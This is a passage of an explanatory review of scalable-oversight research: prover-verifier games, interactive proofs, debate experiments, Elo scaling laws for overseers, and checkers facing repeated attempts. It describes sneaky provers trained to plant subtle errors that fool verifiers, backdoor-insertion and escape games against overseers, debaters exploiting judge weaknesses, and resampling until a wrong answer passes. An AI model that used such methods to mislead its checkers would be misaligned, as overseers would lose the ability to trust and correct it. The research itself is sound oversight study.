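The method applies only to claims that are definitely true or false, so "the refusal was fair" must first be turned into an exact specification. Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which a second language model played the person's part, using questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic fields. Answers that the second model accepted without asking for changes were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. In two further tests, the first model was told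 to defend a wrong answer, and the second rejected most of these defences. No people took part, so nobody yet knows how reliably a person would check a model that is trying to mislead her.

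## What happens in experiments as the gap widens?

In 2024, researchers at OpenAI tested how well people could judge solutions from a model trained to mislead them. Contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution to a grade-school maths problem was right. They could have solved such problems with more time, so the limit simulated a gap in ability. Other researchers create the gap by hiding a text from the checker or by using a smaller model as the checker, and their results depend heavily on which method they use.

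### Training a model to be checkable

In 2021, Cem Anil and colleagues introduced prover-verifier games, in which one neural network learns to send convincing messages and another learns which messages to trust. Anil's team used only small models and toy problems. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to language models from the GPT-4 family.

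A baseline prover was trained only to get the right final answer. It became very accurate but began to solve each question several ways within one solution, and later its text became largely unintelligible. The contractors judged these solutions more slowly and less accurately than those the model wrote before this training. Their accuracy fell most on questions the prover often got wrong, where a check matters most.

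In the game, one model, the prover, plays two roles. It earns a reward for solutions that a small verifier rates as convincing, but these must be correct when it is prompted to be helpful and incorrect when it is prompted to be sneaky. Each round starts with a new verifier, which learns from correct and incorrect solutions that provers wrote in earlier rounds. The prover then trains against that verifier.

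Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier, and its mistakes became subtler. In one late example, it turned a single sentence into the wrong equation. Meanwhile, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the untrained model's, and far more of them were correct. But the helpful prover still solved fewer problems than the baseline. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. They suggest that a developer might avoid it by letting one model solve the problem freely and training another to rewrite the solution for a reader.

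The contractors also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, so tricks that fool a small model seem to fool people in a hurry too. This comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed.

A wider gap sometimes helped. The game worked when the verifier had between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's computing power in training. At 1/10,000, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. A verifier as large as the prover also failed, because it stopped getting harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it, though they can't rule out poor training settings as the cause.

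They also trained separate provers purely to attack the verifiers. When the verifier was 1/100 of the prover's size, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps after the initial round. When it was 1/1,000 of the prover's size, some attacks kept succeeding until round four. All the attackers came from the same family as the helpful prover, so the experiment doesn't show how the verifier would fare against a stronger attacker.

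### Letting the verifier ask questions

Kirchner's prover sends one message and the verifier can't reply, but *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) lets the verifier ask questions. It proves that two networks form a valid interactive proof exactly when they reach a certain approximate equilibrium, in which the verifier's strategy is the one that works best once the prover has responded as well as it can. Such an equilibrium limits the error on the worst possible input, whereas ordinary training has the much weaker goal of reducing the average error on a set of examples.

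One of their tasks is to tell whether two graphs of about ten points are the same graph drawn differently. They gave the verifier a neural network with too few layers to distinguish many of the pairs by itself. When the verifier could question one prover, it learned to classify valid cases almost perfectly. It gained nothing from a single message, from a debate or from two separate provers.

Being able to ask questions helps the verifier because it can pick a point in one graph and ask the prover for its counterpart in the other. This method is still available with two provers, but it is harder to learn. The verifiers that benefited most were too small to solve the task alone but large enough to learn how to use the prover's answers.

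The other task was to judge whether a Python program met its description. Half the programs contained a planted bug, typically a change of about seven characters. GPT-4o was the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. The protocols in which the verifier questioned one or two provers were the most accurate, about 11% above a verifier trained alone. Some of this gain may reflect a weak baseline, because the lone verifier also became much more accurate when the true label sometimes replaced the verifier's guess during training.

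Hammond and Adam-Day measured how far the models were from a sound protocol by running each test case ten times and counting the cases that the verifier got wrong every time. A sound protocol would leave almost none. The new training method reduced this count for every protocol, so all of them had such cases before. In a conference talk on the work, Hammond and Adam-Day (2025) said that the equilibria were challenging to reach and that training algorithms still needed much progress.

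### Missing facts and difficult reasoning

Most experiments on debate compare it with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. In many versions, the researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) asked questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. Human judges got 88% right after a debate, compared with 60% without help. When weaker language models were the judges, accuracy rose from 48% to 76%. In the same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on maths, coding and logic problems that the judge could see in full. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these problems, and it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

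These results fit together if debate helps mainly by supplying missing facts. A debater can settle a question about a hidden story by quoting one sentence. In a maths problem, the judge already has every fact and needs to follow the reasoning, which a quotation doesn't make easier. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that debate's advantage also shrinks when judges can read the story.

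Consultancy can get worse as the gap grows. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which judges agreed with stronger consultants more often and were less accurate as a result. Zhang and colleagues attribute many of the errors in an earlier experiment with human judges to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. But a consultant who must defend a wrong answer half the time is an easy baseline to beat, since a real system would normally argue for the answer it reached.

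Elasky and colleagues therefore let each model argue for what it believed. A strong model proposed an answer, and in the debate condition a second copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed. A weaker judge then decided whether the answer was right. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles, and the judge could see the whole problem. The score, macro-F1, averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

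| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems each model solves alone | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | 7 to 14 points, depending on the prompt |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | 1.4 points (could be chance) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | −0.2 points (could be chance) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | 14 points |
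| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | 16 points |

The gap in problem-solving doesn't predict how much debate helps. The top two rows have the same nine-point gap, but debate clearly helped in only one. The benefit depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better at this, so its arguments couldn't help the judge.

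Those judges also did less of their own checking in debates. The gpt-oss judge did its own verification in only 16–31% of the correct verdicts reviewed, compared with 67–82% under consultancy. It summarised the critic's objection as if it were testimony. Both failures occurred in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show which mattered more, and five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

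Where debate helped, judges approved fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. The critic's opening statement produced all the gain, and later rebuttals changed almost no verdicts. For tasks like these, one independent critique is as good as a full debate and takes less work. But nobody told either model to lie, so the experiment tests whether a critic can catch honest mistakes.

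### Human judges who start with the wrong belief

The newest large experiment with people used questions that most of them knew little about. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people and wrote 100 questions on ten scientific and technological subjects. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported early research. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a correct general belief about the subject and half with a false one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated in three short turns each.

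Judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. Under consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people but consultancy doesn't.

The comparison is less clear than it looks, because there were only two possible answers and the debate group started below 50%. If the debate had just confused people into guessing, their accuracy would have risen to about 50%. The percentages fit a group of 92 judges, of whom 53 were right afterwards. If the group was that size, coin-flipping would do at least as well about 9% of the time. The consultancy group started at about 50%, so guessing wouldn't have raised its accuracy. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the reported p-value of 1.0 means this is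 no evidence of a real effect.

Weighted voting gave the best result for human judges, a rise from 45.8% to 65.3%. When judges who were similar to each other discussed the question, those in the minority more often gave up a right answer than corrected a wrong one.

Language model judges gained much less from debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall may be due to chance. These models already answered most questions correctly, so a debate could fix fewer mistakes and had more chances to mislead them.

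The models in all these debates had no special training in debating. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that did train models through debate. In one, the training improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the other, it led to less reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly) than ordinary training on AI feedback did.

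### Rating overseers like chess players

Separate experiments can't easily show how success changes with the size of the gap, because each uses its own tasks and models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, put 14 language models on a common scale. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. The chance that the overseer wins is

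1 / (1 + 10^((attacker's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

so a player rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in eleven.

Engels and colleagues give each model two ratings in each game, one as an overseer and one as an attacker. They plot these against the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They expect each curve to be flat while a model is too weak to play, then rise in a straight line, and then level off when further ability no longer helps, but they fit only as much of this shape as the data support.

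The experiments used four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden killer. In the debate game, the judge is the overseer and the debaters are the attackers. In the backdoor game, the attacker hides a malicious change in a program and the overseer inspects the code. In the war game, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company, and another language model narrates the story and decides whether the AI escaped.

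| Game | Which ratings rise with general ability | Predicted success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both, the overseer's faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Mainly the judge's | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Both, the attacker's faster | 10.0% |
| War game | Mainly the overseer's | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is far higher than the other rates, but it is close to no oversight at all, because a judge who flips a coin wins half of the time. In the backdoor game, more capable models won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but they were no better at hiding the ones that did. This makes the backdoor result slightly less worrying than it looks.

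All four percentages are extrapolations, because no two models in the study were 400 points apart. The largest gap in general rating was 274 points, between the strongest model (1377) and the weakest (1103). The attackers were also only playing a role assigned by a prompt.

### Overseeing in several steps

A weak overseer might do better by checking a slightly stronger system, which then checks a still stronger one, and so on. Engels and colleagues calculate when this helps. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

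Suppose that each point of general ability adds one point to both game ratings, and that the game favours the overseer by 400 points when the two sides are equally capable. An overseer facing a system 1,000 points more capable is then 600 points behind and wins about 3% of the time. If oversight instead proceeds in five steps, each covering a capability gap of 200 points, the overseer is 200 points ahead at each step and wins 76% of the time. The chance of winning all five steps is 0.76⁵, or about 25%.

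If the game gives neither side an advantage, the direct attempt succeeds 0.3% of the time, and an attempt in five steps succeeds only 0.08% of the time. Extra steps help only in games where an overseer has an advantage over an equally capable opponent, so the choice of game matters more than the number of steps.

Even in the favourable case, oversight fails three times out of four. To succeed 99% of the time over five steps, the overseer would have to win each step about 99.8% of the time, which requires a lead of almost 1,100 points each time. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, but a system that gets past its overseer becomes the overseer for the next step and might help its successor deceive the people at the start of the chain.

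### When a wrong answer gets many attempts

So far the prover has made each claim once. A strong model can cheaply produce a thousand answers and submit the first one that the checker accepts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives a formula for what happens then. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is right, *τ* the chance that the checker accepts a right answer, and *f* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Each attempt passes with probability

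s = τp + f(1 − p)

and a passing answer is right with probability τp/s. The chance of ending up with a right answer after at most N attempts is therefore (τp/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

On a hard task where 1% of attempts are right, a checker might accept 90% of right answers and only 2% of wrong ones. That sounds like a good checker.

| Attempts allowed | Accepts a right answer | Accepts a wrong answer | Accepts nothing | Accepts a right answer, if *f* were zero |
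|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 97% | 1% |
| 10 | 8% | 17% | 75% | 9% |
| 100 | 30% | 65% | 5% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 31% | 69% | 0% | over 99% |

With ten attempts, the chance of a right answer is nearly as high as with a perfect checker. By a thousand attempts, it has stopped rising at 31%, and only a lower false-acceptance rate can raise it further.

The outcome is worse if the claim is false, because then every acceptance is a mistake. Suppose the bank's AI system writes 100 different justifications for a wrong refusal and the auditor's checker accepts 2% of bad justifications. The chance that at least one gets through is 87%. To keep that chance below 1% over 1,000 attempts, the checker would have to accept no more than about one bad justification in 100,000. The sum-check protocol can easily reach such rates by repetition, but nobody has shown that a language model or a person can.

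Repeating an imperfect check doesn't help if it misses the same errors every time. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models this by giving each wrong answer its own chance of passing, and it cites evidence that stronger generators make errors that are harder to detect. A checker's error rate measured on last year's models may therefore underestimate its error rate on this year's.

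An accepted answer is more likely to be wrong if the model needed many attempts to produce it. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. About 1% of accepted answers are wrong on a task that the model gets right half of the time, but about half are wrong on a task that it gets right 1% of the time. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports this pattern in mathematical reasoning. When human experts rechecked solutions that had passed, the share of wrong ones rose with the number of attempts the model had needed. Language models that did the same rechecking underestimated the problem. An auditor who sees only the accepted attempt can't take the number of attempts into account, so she also needs a record of the failed ones.

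Models seem especially bad at rejecting their own wrong answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) studied models checking their own answers to questions about medical images. The odds of a checking error were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. At that ratio, a model that wrongly rejected 1% of right answers would accept about 36% of wrong ones.

False acceptances can also build up when a system saves accepted results and learns from them. *NOVA* (2026) sets out a theory in which new genuine discoveries become scarcer while the false-acceptance rate stays the same. If a system proposes 10,000 results, of which 100 are new and genuine, a checker that accepts 90% of genuine results and 1% of invalid ones will accept 90 genuine results and 99 invalid ones. If only ten of 10,000 are genuine in a later round, the checker will accept nine of those and about 100 invalid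 ones, so about 92% of the newly saved results will be wrong.

### Tasks without an answer key

Researchers can measure how often a checker is wrong only if they know the right answers. The studies above used maths problems with known solutions, programs with tests, stories that someone had read, and settled facts about technology. Kirchner's method also needs known answers for training. His team hopes that a model trained to be checkable on such problems will stay checkable on others, but they trained on only one dataset. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a critic could break a vague question into smaller objections that a judge can assess, but say they haven't tested this.

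The provers were also much weaker than the ones that worry people most. Contractors with more than 45 seconds could have checked the maths, and specialists could have corrected the debaters on supersonic flight. Nobody has measured what happens when a prover knows ways to mislead that no person has thought of. The trends at small gaps may not continue at larger ones, since Kirchner's training worked with a verifier 1/1,000 of the prover's size and failed at 1/10,000. The experiments also weren't designed to test the arguments that most trouble debate theorists, in which neither side can find the flaw.

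Some outcomes become known later. An auditor could record which approved loans her checker predicted would be repaid, wait several years and count its mistakes. She can't do this for refused applications, because the bank never finds out whether those applicants would have repaid.
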